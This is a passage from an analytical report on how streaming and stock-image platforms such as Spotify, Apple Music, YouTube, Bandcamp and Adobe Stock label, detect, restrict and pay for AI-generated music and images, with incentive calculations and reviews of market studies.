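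Bandcamp's "substantial part" wording covers much more music than Tidal's rule. A songwriter who plays guitar and has a model sing the lead can stay on Tidal but probably not on Bandcamp. The wording prevents uploaders from avoiding the ban by adding a token human part to a generated song, but it is also vaguer, and two reviewers could easily disagree about whether a generated string section is substantial.

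Bandcamp also enforces its rule differently. Hot Press' *Bandcamp bans AI-generated music* (2026) reports that Bandcamp asks users to flag suspicious music for review, and the law firm CMS thinks the platform relies on manual reports and checks. CMS doubts that this will work well, given how badly listeners did in Deezer's blind test. But people who report an album can also consider evidence other than the sound, such as an unknown artist having released forty albums since March or a band never having played a concert.

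Because Bandcamp relies on reports, generated albums that nobody visits will probably stay up. They do little financial harm there, because a buyer's money goes to the artist whose album they bought rather than into a shared pool. Bandcamp's mistakes will also differ from Tidal's. A detector can flag a song that no one has heard, but on Bandcamp a listener has to become suspicious first. That is more likely to happen to an unusually productive electronic musician than to a folk singer with a concert schedule.

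## Spotify, Apple Music and YouTube: relying on uploaders to tell

The bans at Tidal and Bandcamp cover a small part of the market. Spotify alone has 777 million monthly users, according to *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026). Spotify, Apple Music and YouTube still accept fully AI-generated songs. Each has begun to tell listeners where AI was involved, and each relies on uploaders for much of that information.

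### How a disclosure reaches the listener

A musician who releases a song fills in a distributor's form with the title, the writers and the release date. Some distributors now also ask what AI was used for. The distributor puts the answers into a metadata file and sends it to the streaming services along with the audio. The file follows a format from DDEX, a music industry standards body, so every service can read it. Each service decides which parts of the file to show to listeners.

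In September 2025, Spotify announced that it was helping DDEX develop a standard for declaring AI use in separate parts of a song, such as the vocals, instruments or post-production. A songwriter who plays guitar and uses a model for the lead vocal could declare only the vocal as AI-generated, which a yes-or-no label for the whole song wouldn't allow. Spotify named 19 companies working on the standard with it, including the large distributors DistroKid and CD Baby.

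In April 2026, Spotify began to show these declarations, which it calls AI Credits, in the song credits in its mobile app. It warned that a song without one may still use AI, and that some distributors didn't yet let musicians declare AI use.

By August, musicians were submitting tens of thousands of AI credits a day. At about that time, Deezer was finding nearly 90,000 fully generated tracks a day. Comparing the two figures directly would overstate how many uploaders disclose their use of AI, because a song with generated lyrics, vocals and drums can have three credits. If musicians submit 30,000 credits a day and the average song has three, only 10,000 songs carry them, and some of those will be AI-assisted songs that Deezer wouldn't flag.

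### Where silence pays

The uploader has the most to gain from leaving the AI question blank. Disclosing AI use may put some listeners off, and on some services the song also loses recommendations or royalties. The distributor has little reason to question a blank answer, because it earns fees or a share of royalties from the song either way. Fines for fake streams give distributors a reason to check a song's streams, but not how the uploader made it.

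Whether silence pays depends on three things. Let *L* be the income an uploader loses by declaring, *q* the chance that the service finds out about an undeclared song, and *P* any extra penalty for having kept quiet. An uploader who declares loses *L*. One who stays silent loses *q*(*L* + *P*) on average. Honesty is the cheaper choice only when

q × (L + P) > L

Suppose a song would earn $100, a declaration would cost $40 of that, and the service catches one silent uploader in four. If those caught lose the same $40 but pay no penalty, silence costs $10 on average. The penalty, *P*, would have to exceed $120 for declaring to cost less than silence. If *P* is zero, even a perfect detector would only make the two cost the same.

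| System | What a declaration costs | What happens to an undeclared song or artist if the service finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify AI Credits | Any listeners who avoid AI | Spotify has announced no penalty |
| Spotify AI Persona badge | Most recommendations | The same, with a slightly different badge |
| Apple Music tags | Any listeners who avoid the label | Apple asks the label or distributor to add the tag |
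| YouTube, fully generated songs | Subscription royalties | The same |

None of these has a clear *P*. Spotify keeps *L* low for AI Credits by promising not to downrank songs because of what their makers disclose, which is probably why people submit the credits. But this also means the credits can't limit a flood of AI-generated songs. Once a service puts uploaders at a disadvantage for disclosing AI use, it has to find those who don't disclose it.

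### Apple Music

Apple introduced tags for AI-generated tracks, compositions, artwork and music videos in March 2026 and said it would later require them. On 20 August, it emailed its suppliers the details, according to *Apple Music will soon get visible labels for AI-generated content* (Mendes, 2026). Suppliers must add a tag wherever AI created a material portion of the content. Apple planned to show the tags to listeners as "Made With AI" labels later in the year.

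The rule is broad enough that a band that plays every note on its record still has to tag the artwork if the sleeve uses an AI-generated picture. Producers could also honestly disagree about whether a generated string part behind the last chorus is "material" or decoration.

Apple has said little about how it checks the tags, but it must have some method of its own. In April, one month after the tags appeared and four months before the August email, it was already counting more than a third of its deliveries as fully generated. Uploaders are very unlikely to have tagged that many songs voluntarily, so the figure probably came from a detector.

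Apple took this approach in December, when reporters brought a set of songs to its attention. It asked the record labels and distributors that had supplied the songs to review them and add the tags, rather than tagging them itself. Human musicians are fairly safe under this procedure, since a detector's result alone isn't enough to get a song tagged. But it relies on the same companies that left the tags off, or whose customers did.

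The other well-known Apple figure is that generated tracks get less than 0.5% of listening, which Barmack takes as a sign that the songs "aren't landing with consumers". Comparing this with their one-third share of uploads exaggerates how badly they do, because people mostly play older music. Suppose songs delivered in the past year get 10% of all plays. If generated songs made up a third of those deliveries and performed as well as the human ones, they would get about 3.3% of plays. Their actual share of under 0.5% would be perhaps seven times smaller than that. This is still a poor result, but the gap is far smaller than the 67-fold one between the two headline numbers.

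### Spotify's AI Persona badge

On 11 August 2026, Spotify announced its newest label, a badge for artists whose public identity is AI-generated. The badge describes who an artist appears to be, not how the artist made the music. The Velvet Sundown was a clear earlier example of such an artist. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025), a paper on Spotify and cultural labour, recounts that the band passed 850,000 monthly listeners on Spotify before its self-described creator revealed in July 2025 that it was wholly AI-generated. According to Fortune (2026), the people behind the band had also distributed generated photographs of its imaginary musicians.

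Spotify defines an AI Persona as an artist whose public identity represents "an AI-generated photorealistic human". An artist who discloses this gets an "AI Persona" badge, and one whom Spotify's reviewers identify gets a "Likely AI Persona" badge. Either way, Spotify leaves the artist's music out of its editorial playlists and algorithmic recommendations, unless a listener shows deliberate interest, for example by following the artist.

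Because the two badges have the same effect, the creator of an invented singer gains nothing by disclosing early. Spotify also reviews only artists whose audience has passed a certain size. Until a persona reaches that size, it can appear in recommendations as long as its creator doesn't disclose it. After that, a review removes it from recommendations, just as disclosure would have, but it has already benefited from them. Spotify says the threshold keeps the number of profiles manageable and the reviews accurate. The threshold also means that most listeners will see badges on the profiles they visit.

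The badge can also miss people who upload AI-generated songs and apply to musicians who make their own. Someone who uploads a thousand Suno songs under their own name and photograph doesn't count as an AI Persona. Tubefilter's *Spotify is cracking down on AI slop* (2026) makes this criticism, noting that people who prompt for songs can keep posting them if they build a personal brand around the work. A songwriter who plays all their own music but uses an AI-generated face as a profile picture does seem to meet the definition, and would lose recommendations as a result.

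That songwriter can appeal. Spotify notifies artists when it applies a badge, but the badge stays up if they do nothing, and Spotify makes the final decision. Replacing the picture might prompt another review, but putting up a real photograph is a considerable sacrifice for someone who chose anonymity for good reasons, such as a teacher who doesn't want pupils to find the songs.

Spotify also gives artists a "Verified by Spotify" badge, which means that a real person is behind the profile. By October, more than 300,000 artists had one. Spotify says they include more than 99% of the artists listeners actively search for. Many real musicians still have no badge, mostly ones listeners don't yet search for.

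### What the 75 million removed tracks were

Spotify's best-known figure is the 75 million tracks it removed, which many reports describe as AI music. Paul (2026), in *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’*, also mentions spam, but TechSpot's *Spotify is deleting millions of AI-generated music tracks to fend off spammers* (2026) calls all 75 million AI-generated.

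In September 2025, Spotify announced that it had removed over 75 million "spammy tracks" in the previous 12 months, "a period marked by the explosion of generative AI tools", but it didn't say how many of them were AI-generated. Spotify said that AI makes spam easier to produce. The methods it listed were mass uploads, duplicates, titles written to catch searches, and artificially short tracks, all of which are possible without AI. One common method is to cut a recording into pieces of just over 30 seconds, the length at which Spotify counts a stream.

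Deezer's figures suggest that generated tracks were a minority of the 75 million Spotify removed. Deezer flagged 13.4 million generated tracks in all of 2025, and distributors generally send the same files to both services. Even if Spotify had received and removed all of those tracks, they would make up only 18% of its removals. Spotify may get many uploads that Deezer doesn't, and Deezer's detector missed some tracks at the time, but these differences would have to be very large to raise the share from 18% to more than half.

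Another confusion concerns dates. On 20 October 2026, Spotify published an update that again mentioned removing more than 75 million tracks. Reports disagree on when this happened:

- EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) writes that Spotify removed them for serious or repeated violations and specified no period.
- Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*, puts the removals "in the last year".
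- TechSpot, writing in July, had placed them in 2025.

In October, Spotify was most likely repeating its earlier figure of 75 million. Sam Duboff, a Spotify director, was already using that figure in July 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Spotify removes 75m AI ‘slop’ tracks from its platform* (2026). The October figure could also be a new total for a second year that happens to match the first. It is hard to believe that it is a running total, because Spotify would then have removed hardly anything since September 2025. Adding the two figures to get 150 million would probably count the same tracks twice.

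Spotify reported for the first time in its October update that it had kept more than 50 million tracks out of recommendations in 2026 because it considers them spam or slop. These tracks may still be on the service and can earn royalties if they pass its 1,000-stream minimum. Spotify identifies them using metadata, upload patterns, listener feedback and other companies' AI detectors, according to EconoTimes. It spent six months adjusting the system after studying which tracks listeners ignored, rejected or skipped.

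So Spotify does run detectors on its music, but it uses them to decide what to recommend and leaves it to uploaders to say how they made a song. This is a sensible way to use an unreliable tool, up to a point, because a human song that the detector flags can still do well if its upload history is normal and people play it to the end. But the musician never sees a label, so has nothing to appeal. A composer of difficult music, which most people skip, could be treated like a spammer and notice only that few new listeners arrive.

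### YouTube stops paying from subscriptions

YouTube went further than Spotify and Apple on 4 December 2026. Waleed Diab, who runs its business with record companies, announced in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (2026) that YouTube is excluding fully generated tracks from subscription payouts. AI-assisted songs still qualify.

Suppose the subscription pool is $1,000 and fully generated songs get 1% of the plays. Those songs used to receive $10. Now the full $1,000 goes to the other 99% of plays, so a band that used to earn $100 gets $101.01.

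Generated songs can still earn advertising money. Flynn (2026), in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*, reports Diab's distinction between advertising revenue and the shared pool that pays human artists. The distinction makes some sense because the maker of an ordinary YouTube video gets a share of the revenue from the ads on that video. An ad on a generated song therefore doesn't directly reduce anyone else's payment, though the song still takes up viewers' time. YouTube also keeps a share of the ad revenue, so it benefits from letting these songs earn money.

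Michael Smith's bots were so profitable because a cheap subscription account could draw far more from the pool than it paid in. The change prevents this for songs that YouTube recognises as AI-generated. A fraudster could still move to free accounts and collect ad money, or try to pass the songs off as human-made.

To prevent that, YouTube identifies fully generated tracks through its own technology and digital watermarks as well as uploaders' disclosures, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’*. Watermarks help only if the generator's maker adds them, and YouTube's owner, Google, makes a music generator called Lyria. The report gives no error rates for the technology. A musician whose track YouTube wrongly classes as fully generated would lose its subscription income but keep its ad income and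 audience, a milder result than under Tidal's ban.

Music executives had lobbied YouTube for months to make this change and had pressed Spotify to do the same. Diab told the Financial Times that cheap tracks were drawing "market share and money away from human artists", but also that the financial impact so far was not significant. These claims can both be true. YouTube paid the music industry more than $8 billion in the year to June 2025. Generated songs make up less than 0.5% of listening on Apple Music. If they took 0.5% of YouTube's payments, they would receive about $40 million, which is very little for the industry even though it would be a large sum for one fraudster. YouTube won't say how much generated music it holds, so outsiders can only make rough guesses like this one.

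The same announcement introduced a tool that scans YouTube's videos for AI imitations of a singer's voice. Artists have to opt in, and they decide whether to request removal of a match or leave it up. The tool builds on a similar one for faces and on Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copies of recordings. Content ID also lets rights holders collect the money a copy earns, an option the voice tool doesn't offer yet.

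Spotify has prohibited unauthorised voice clones since September 2025, but singers have to do more of the work of finding clones of their own voices. Some uploaders also deliver songs under a better-known artist's name, so Spotify has been testing a feature that lets artists approve releases before they appear on their profiles. It plans to offer the feature to all artists by the end of 2026. These measures address impersonation, which royalty rules hardly affect, but they give artists one more thing to check.

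### The leaked record-company study

On 7 December 2026, The Guardian described an internal study by one of the three major record companies, without naming the company. The study checked how five services labelled AI acts, including Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue. *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026) reports that the same fully generated release could carry a label on one service and none on another, and that some unlabelled tracks had millions of plays. The study rated Deezer the most consistent.

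The Guardian asked each service about particular tracks and artist pages.

| Service | Response |
|---|---|
| Spotify | It doesn't label AI personas unless listeners might mistake them for humans. |
| Apple Music | It is asking the labels and distributors involved to review the tracks and add tags. |
| YouTube | It updated the tracks in question. |
| Deezer | Uploaders can use tools to remove the traces that its detector looks for. A future update would probably catch these tracks. |
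| Tidal | No reply. |

Spotify's answer doesn't explain the cases it was asked about. Some of those acts were presenting themselves as human musicians, which is what the badge is for, but they had no badge when the article appeared. Anadolu Ajansı's summary of the *Guardian* story reports that Apple didn't say whether it would label the tracks. That is compatible with Houghton's account, since asking a distributor to add a tag doesn't guarantee that listeners will see it.

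The study shows that some popular generated music lacks labels, but not how often this happens. Neither account gives the number of tracks checked, and a record company has an interest in showing that its competitors' songs go unlabelled. Anyone who looks for missing labels only among acts already known to be generated will find some on any service. A fairer test would use every available method to check a random sample of what people play.

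Such a test should count plays as well as tracks. At Deezer's stated miss rate of about 2 in 1,000, some 180 generated tracks a day still go undetected. Most of them will never find an audience, but an uploader who expects a song to be popular has the best reason to pay for a tool that hides its origin. A service could therefore label 99.8% of its generated tracks, while those labelled tracks account for a much smaller share of the plays that generated music gets.

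Labels also differ between services because they describe different things. Spotify's badge describes an artist's identity, Deezer's label describes a recording, and YouTube Music labels songs in which AI played a significant role. A singer with a real name and a generated voice could correctly be labeled on two of these services and not on the third. Listeners who use more than one service have no easy way to know that the labels differ in meaning.

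### What labels do to listeners

Most people tell pollsters they want labels. Experiments are a better guide to what labels do, and their results are mixed. In *AI composer bias*, Shank, Stefanik and colleagues (2023) told people that a piece of music was by an AI or by a human and asked how much they liked it. The supposed composer made no difference to how much people liked electronic music, but they liked human-sounding classical excerpts less when they thought an AI had composed them.

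The researchers suspected that listeners already half expect electronic music to be machine-made. If so, an AI label would hurt a generated folk ballad most and a generated techno track very little. It would also hurt honest AI-assisted musicians most in genres where listeners care about a human voice, and these musicians could avoid the harm by not disclosing that they used AI.

Liking an excerpt in an experiment is different from choosing what to play. On a phone, the listener first has to notice a small badge, and many people play music without looking at the screen. Apple is well placed to measure the labels' effect because suppliers have been adding tags since March that listeners couldn't see. When the labels become visible, Apple can compare plays, skips and saves of the tagged tracks before and after, using similar untagged tracks to allow for other changes. Voluntarily tagged tracks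 may not be typical, but the test would be far larger than any laboratory could run.

Labelling only some generated songs may lead listeners to assume that songs without a label are human-made. The best evidence for this effect comes from research on news. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed more than 5,000 people a set of headlines. When some of the false headlines carried a warning, people rated the false headlines without one as more accurate than they did when no headlines carried warnings.

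This is partly reasonable. Imagine 100 new songs, 40 of them generated.

| Generated songs with a label | Songs without a label | Generated songs among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| 10 | 90 | 30 (33%) |
| 38 | 62 | 2 (3%) |

A missing label is evidence that a song is human-made, and the evidence gets stronger as labelling improves. A service that relies on voluntary disclosure is probably closer to the second row of the table than the third, but its listeners can't tell which, so they may give a missing label too much weight. The table counts songs rather than plays, so the risk is much smaller for someone who mostly plays famous artists.

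In a second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues also marked some true headlines as verified. People then stopped reading a missing warning as approval, because it could also mean that nobody had checked. Spotify's verified badge might do the same for music, but it applies to the artist rather than the recording. Artists who use AI in their work can keep the badge as long as they present themselves honestly, yet a fan could easily take it as a guarantee that a human sang the song. An inexpensive survey could test whether listeners make that mistake.

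### The case for permissive rules

Diab defends YouTube's approach on the grounds that the site grew by letting people upload things no broadcaster would have commissioned, some of which found large audiences. He told Flynn that the company aims "to provide guardrails while allowing potentially new things to grow". He also argues that musicians who get help from AI should still earn money and appear in recommendations.

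Spotify calls AI use "a spectrum, not a binary", and it doesn't want to punish people for disclosing it. This is a serious argument, because detectors handle partly generated songs badly. A platform that enforces a strict rule with an unreliable detector will penalize some musicians who did nothing wrong. If it relies on disclosure instead, it will penalize only those who admit to using AI.

Critics reply that the services are using the difficulty as an excuse. The copyright campaigner Ed Newton-Rex called their approach "very permissive" and said enforcement relies too much on voluntary disclosure. Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, a former head of the trade body UK Music, pointed to Deezer, Tidal and YouTube as proof that platforms can act.

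The critics are right about labels, at least for popular songs. A service can keep generated music available and pay for it, and still check for itself which of its most-played songs are generated. It can afford to check a few thousand popular songs by hand even if it can't afford to check every upload. The permissive argument is stronger against bans and against withholding money from mixed work, and weaker where a company already runs detectors, as Spotify does, but doesn't show listeners the results.

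### The dispute over charts

In July 2026, the major record companies called for charts around the world to exclude AI-generated songs (Tate, 2026, *Major labels call for AI slop songs to be banned*). Deezer's two surveys suggest that public support for such a rule is growing.

Sweden's official chart had already applied such a rule, which bars songs that are mainly AI-generated. In January 2026, it excluded a song by an artist called Jacub that had been streamed millions of times on Spotify. The producers objected that experienced musicians had put a great deal of work into the song and that AI had been a tool. The dispute was over how much human work is enough, which a detector can't settle.

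A chart is nevertheless one of the easier places to apply a strict rule. It has perhaps a hundred entries a week, so its compilers can ask each new artist for session files and talk to the people involved before deciding. A musician wrongly excluded loses publicity, which can matter a great deal in the week of a first hit, but the song stays available and keeps earning. Record companies also benefit directly, since each generated song removed makes room for another, often one of theirs. But a chart that leaves out songs people are playing is a less accurate measure of what is popular, so the compilers would do well to publish what they excluded and why.

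## Adobe Stock: accepting generated images under a label and a filter

Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, runs Adobe Stock, one of the largest stock-image sites, which sell ready-made pictures for articles, advertisements and presentations. Adobe Stock has accepted generated images since December 2022. Like Spotify and Apple Music, it asks uploaders to say when they used AI, but it also reviews every item before publication and can close the account of anyone who breaks the rules.

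### How a flood reaches buyers

A contributor earns a royalty each time a customer licenses one of their pictures. The royalty is usually 33% of the price, according to Adobe's *Royalty rates for content*, so a contributor earns 99 cents per photo from a customer who pays $29.99 a month for ten photos. On the largest subscriptions, the minimum royalty is 33 to 38 cents. Adobe normally pays out only once a contributor has earned $25, which takes 76 sales at 33 cents each.

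This formula has no shared royalty pool, so a generated image that nobody licenses takes no money from photographers. Michael Smith's kind of fraud is also much less attractive on Adobe Stock, because someone who buys their own pictures gets back only about a third of what they spend.

Near-duplicate generated images do harm by crowding search results. Suppose a designer searches for "tired nurse" and sees a page of 100 pictures, 30 of which are versions of the same generated one. The designer is effectively choosing between 71 pictures, and the duplicates have displaced 29 others. One designer in PetaPixel's *Designers Complain AI is Making Stock Photo Websites ‘Unusable’* (2025) reported spending twice as long on searches as before. For someone whose time costs $30 an hour, ten extra minutes cost $5, five times as much as the photographer earns from a 99-cent licence.

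Some buyers also need to know that a picture shows something real. In the forum thread *Adobe stock is no longer fit for professional use* (2025), someone working on an environmental documentary series describes downloading previews of ten clips, at least three of which turned out to be generated. The generated clips had no label and nearly ended up in the finished programme.

### What contributors have to declare

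Contributors must tick a box marked "Created using generative AI tools", and a second box if the picture shows people or property that don't exist. Adobe's definition, given in *Submit generative AI content*, covers work made "in whole or in part" with AI and is much broader than Tidal's.

Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines* require a label when AI changed or added a primary subject, but exempt smaller edits. A photographer must label an image after using AI to add a dog to an empty field, but not after using it to extend the field or remove a passer-by. Recolouring the main subject counts as a change, so a photograph of a red car that AI has turned blue gets the same label as a fully generated image of a car.

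Contributors also choose a file type based on how the image looks. Anything that looks as if it came from a camera goes under "Photos", and other still images generally go under "Illustrations". A buyer who limits a search to photos will therefore still see generated images. When Adobe first announced that it accepted generated work, it mentioned only illustrations.

Adobe bars contributors from putting the names of artists, real people or fictional characters in prompts, titles or keywords unless they have the rights. A picture of an identifiable person needs a signed release from that person. Titles may not suggest that a generated picture shows a newsworthy event, and Adobe keeps generated work out of its Illustrative Editorial collection, which holds pictures of real brands and products for use in news and commentary. A newspaper can still license a generated picture to go with a story,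 but Adobe's terms require the newspaper to mark it clearly.

The ban on artists' names in prompts is hard to enforce because Adobe can read an image's title but usually has no record of what someone typed into Midjourney. In September 2024, Adobe introduced software to detect artists' names and called the task "difficult and often imperfect". It had also tripled its moderation team. Its audits had led it to remove or reclassify more than 100,000 items, but in early 2025 it was accepting that many generated images in less than three hours.

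### Whether the threat keeps labels honest

The best argument for trusting the labels comes from *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025), a study of a large stock-image marketplace. The paper doesn't name the marketplace, but the description fits Adobe Stock. It reports that contributors who lie about using AI face suspension and the removal of all their images. It also argues that contributors gain little by lying, because every image sells at the same price.

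Suppose a portfolio earns $300 a year, and labelling it would cost $60 because some buyers filter out generated work. If getting caught means losing the whole $300, the contributor does better by labelling when the chance of getting caught is above 20%. The penalty is a weaker deterrent for someone with a new account, who has little to lose and may be able to open another. The music services have no comparable penalty.

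Uniform prices don't remove the incentive to leave generated images unlabelled either, because an unlabelled image still reaches buyers who filter out generated work. Those buyers are likely to be the ones who care most about whether an image was generated.

Buyers keep finding unlabelled work. In January 2025, one designer estimated that the filter was about 50% effective. In the thread *Images are overwhelmingly AI generated* (2025), customers were still complaining in spring 2026 that obviously generated pictures got past it. These complaints come from people annoyed enough to post, so we can't tell from them how often the filter fails, and some of the pictures may be human work that looks artificial. But *GenAI asset in search results despite "Exclude Generative AI" filter* (2025) describes a poster template with "AI generative" in its title, which a simple keyword check would have caught.

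### The default that lasted three days

The "Exclude Generative AI" filter is off by default. Customers who want it have had to open a panel, find the right section and tick a box on every visit. Many have asked Adobe to save their choice.

On 10 January 2025, contributors noticed that the filter was already on when they opened the search page. Their thread, *ATTENTION! Starting today, Adobe Stock hides AI images for customers BY DEFAULT!* (2025), made it sound like a new policy for everyone. By 13 January, the filter was no longer on by default. On 15 January, an Adobe employee wrote that the company periodically tests features on "a subset of our customers".

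Contributors of generated images were right to worry about the default, because a filter that starts switched on affects everyone who never changes the settings. If people have to switch it on themselves, as with Deezer's search switch, it affects only those who know about it and use it.

Adobe hasn't published what it learned from the test. The results would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the test both switched the filter on and opened the panel so that customers could see the filter existed. Adobe could have tested these changes separately by showing one group an open panel with the filter off. If many people in that group had switched the filter on, excluding generated images by default would have been easier to defend. Customers had asked for a setting that stays where they leave it, which would have annoyed far fewer people.

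### Kneschke's count

The most widely quoted figures come from Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer who has tracked Adobe Stock since 2023. By his count, generated work made up 47.85% of the site's images on 8 April 2025, according to CineD's *AI Flood on Adobe Stock*. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* gives the underlying counts as 313 million generated images and 342 million others.

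PetaPixel doesn't explain how he counted. The obvious method is to use the filter to show only generated images, then to exclude them, and note the total each time. An outsider can count only what contributors have labelled, so unlabelled generated images would end up among the 342 million. PetaPixel calls those "actual photographs", but they presumably include drawings too. Adobe disputed the percentage but gave no alternative in the statement PetaPixel quotes.

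The table also includes his earlier figures, one of them from Shotkit's *Is AI replacing stock photos*, and a later figure from a volunteer on Adobe's forum.

| Date | Generated | Everything else | Generated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 8.5 million | About 330 million (calculated) | 2.5% |
| May 2024 | Not given | Not given | 15% |
| April 2025 | 313 million | 342 million | 47.85% |
| October 2025, all types of item | About 400 million (calculated) | 434 million | About 48% |

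The first and third rows are hard to reconcile. They imply that contributors added only about 10 million other images in two years, and nothing else suggests that photographers nearly stopped uploading. The 2023 total may have included videos, or Adobe may have deleted a lot of old material.

### Did the upload limits stop the growth?

At first sight, the share stopped rising after April 2025. Adobe introduced upload limits in May, so it is tempting to credit them.

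But the October figure covers every type of item, including videos and templates. That probably explains most of the jump in "everything else" from 342 to 434 million, since people are unlikely to have added 92 million ordinary images in six months. Generated work may therefore have passed half of all images without anyone recording it. For example, if 380 million of the generated items were images and the other images had grown to 350 million, the generated share would have been 52%.

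Growth slowed in 2025. Adobe accepted more than 29 million generated images a month in January and February, according to Kneschke. From April to October the total rose by about 87 million, or 13 million a month, and some of that increase was probably video.

The limits can't be the only reason, because Adobe had already begun refusing more work. By the end of March, one contributor was complaining that their acceptance rate had fallen from 95% to 20% or less. The usual reason for refusal was "similar content". Adobe also had a backlog, and some waits for publication had grown from a few days to more than two months. Some contributors may have given up. If Adobe published monthly counts of submissions and refusals, they would show whether people submitted less after May or Adobe refused more.

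Adobe Stock has kept growing. Digital Camera World's *How Adobe Stock AI Studio is helping brands build better image libraries* reports that the site had nearly 1 billion items in 2026, but doesn't say how many are AI-generated.

### What the limits cost newcomers

On 20 May, Adobe (2025) announced limits on how much a contributor may submit in a week and how much they may have waiting for review. Amazon publishes its cap on new books, but Adobe's limits vary by account, depending on past approvals and sales. Contributors learn their limits when they reach them.

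This is a sensible way to ration reviewers' time, since someone whose work usually passes and sells is more likely to submit images worth reviewing. It is also circular, because a newcomer needs pictures on the site to make sales and needs sales to be allowed more pictures.

The limits apply to photographs as well as generated images. In *Approval rate* (July 2026), rookiephotographer wrote that Adobe reviewed only two to four of their submissions a day and blocked new ones once about 30 were waiting. At three a day, uploading an archive of 10,000 pictures would take nine years, though the limit should rise well before then if the pictures sell. Some contributors have much higher limits, and the thread *Download limits* (2025) mentions an allowance of 500 a week. But in *Upload Limit Reached* (2025), a new contributor describes hitting the limit before uploading anything.

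Similarity rules also lead to legitimate pictures being rejected. Adobe allows at most three versions of a similar picture, which is reasonable for someone who can generate forty from one prompt, but a wildlife photographer may have good reason to offer six pictures of the same owl. A forum volunteer complained that Adobe had refused images of hers that were unique.

Few of these decisions seem to reach a formal appeal. In its report under the European Union's Digital Services Act, Adobe (2026) counts only 117 Adobe Stock appeals in 2025, so the figure presumably excludes ordinary refusals. Adobe reversed the decision in 34 of them, or 29%. The median appeal took 348 hours, more than two weeks, compared with 13 hours on Behance, Adobe's portfolio site.

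### What happened when a marketplace let generated images in

Goldberg and Lam's study is the best evidence on who gained and who lost, because it has a comparison group. The marketplace let contributors add generated images under ordinary search terms such as "tennis ball", but not to the editorial collection, which supplies most results for brand names such as Starbucks. The branded searches therefore show roughly what would have happened without generated images.

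Goldberg and Lam applied a method economists call difference-in-differences to 1,841 search terms, covering about 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists from 2022 into 2024. For example, suppose new images of tennis balls went from 100 a month to 250, while new images of Starbucks went from 100 to 110. Tennis ball images would probably have grown 10% anyway, to 110, so the estimated effect on them is 250 ÷ 110, an increase of 127%.

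A newer version of the results appears in the abstract of a talk by Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*.

| | Estimated effect of admitting generated images |
|---|---|
| New images | +136% |
| Active artists | +47% |
| New non-generated images | −15% |
| Active artists making non-generated images | −29% |
| Sales of all images | +82% |
| Sales of non-generated images | −28% |

The estimates differ between versions. The 2025 paper found an increase of about 89% in artists and 48% in sales. For the growth in images, it gives 78% in one place and 119% in another. The 119% figure is correct, because 0.786 is a coefficient on a logarithmic scale and e^0.786 − 1 ≈ 1.19. The direction of each change is the same in both versions.

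The newer figures give a rough idea of what happened to individual artists. Sales of non-generated images fell by 28%, and the number of people making them fell by about as much, so sales per remaining artist stayed about the same. Those artists each produced about 20% more images (0.85 ÷ 0.71) for the same number of sales. Most of the lost sales had belonged to people who gave up or switched to AI.

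Artists began leaving early. In the six months after the announcement, monthly production under the affected search terms fell by about 11%. Those who left seem to have been the weaker artists, since the average quality of the remaining work rose slightly.

Searches that mostly return pictures of people gained more generated images than other searches did, yet production of non-generated images fell less, by about 17% compared with 23%. Goldberg and Lam suggest that the rule on signed releases gave an advantage to photographers who work with real models. Buyers may also have preferred photographs of real people because AI still drew faces badly in 2023.

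The study has some weaknesses. The data show whether an image has ever sold, not how often, so an image with 500 sales counts the same as one with a single sale. The two groups of searches also share artists, so if photographers switched from photographing tennis balls to Starbucks cups, the comparison would exaggerate the damage. Goldberg and Lam got similar results when they used a comparison group of brands with less similar images.

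### Whether buyers gained

The rise in sales suggests that buyers found generated images useful, which differs from music, where listeners may care who is singing. A company that needs a picture of a handshake has little reason to care who made it.

Goldberg and Lam also report an increase in quality, which they measured with a model trained on images uploaded before the change to recognize which pictures tend to sell. "Quality" here means resemblance to older pictures that sold, so a generator that imitates popular stock photos will score well. The better non-generated work didn't reach buyers, as the quality of the non-generated images they bought didn't detectably improve. Goldberg and Lam suggest that the influx had made good ones harder to find, which fits the designers' complaints about searching, even though total sales went up.

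The two versions differ on variety. The 2025 paper found generated images made the selection more varied. The 2026 abstract reports that generated images are heavily concentrated in a few kinds of picture, which may limit their value, while non-generated work has moved into niches. Neither version calculates the monetary value of the overall gain to buyers.

The study can't show whether labels helped, because the marketplace required them from the start. Testing that would require a comparison with a similar site that admitted generated images without labels.

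Results from other markets vary. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) studied how the sudden leak of an image generator that was good at anime affected a Chinese platform where customers commission artists. Prices for anime-style work fell, but orders and revenue rose. Commissioned artists can use AI to work faster and charge less, but stock photographers can't lower their prices to compete.

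In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied artists on Pixiv, a site for anime and manga artwork, who did not use AI as a main tool. Illustrators uploaded less after a popular generator appeared, partly because their posts got less attention from viewers. Comic artists were less affected, since a comic has to keep the same style from one picture to the next.

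Buyers of 3D models have been much less interested in generated work than buyers of stock images. 404 Media's *AI Generated 3D Models Flood Market* reports that one in six uploads to the marketplace CGTrader is generated, but generated models bring in only $1 of every $90 in revenue. This comparison makes demand for them look a little weaker than it is, because revenue also comes from models uploaded in earlier years. Still, only 4% of buyers who wanted models for 3D printing said AI works well. Small errors that may go unnoticed in a stock photo, such as a slightly wrong hand, are a bigger problem in 3D printing, where a slightly wrong model can break in the printer.

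### Getty and Shutterstock

Two of Adobe's main competitors refused generated images from contributors. Getty Images owns iStock, which advertises its library as "Always AI-free". The site then encourages customers to change those same photos with AI, according to *"Always AI-free" says iStock* (Juniper, 2026).

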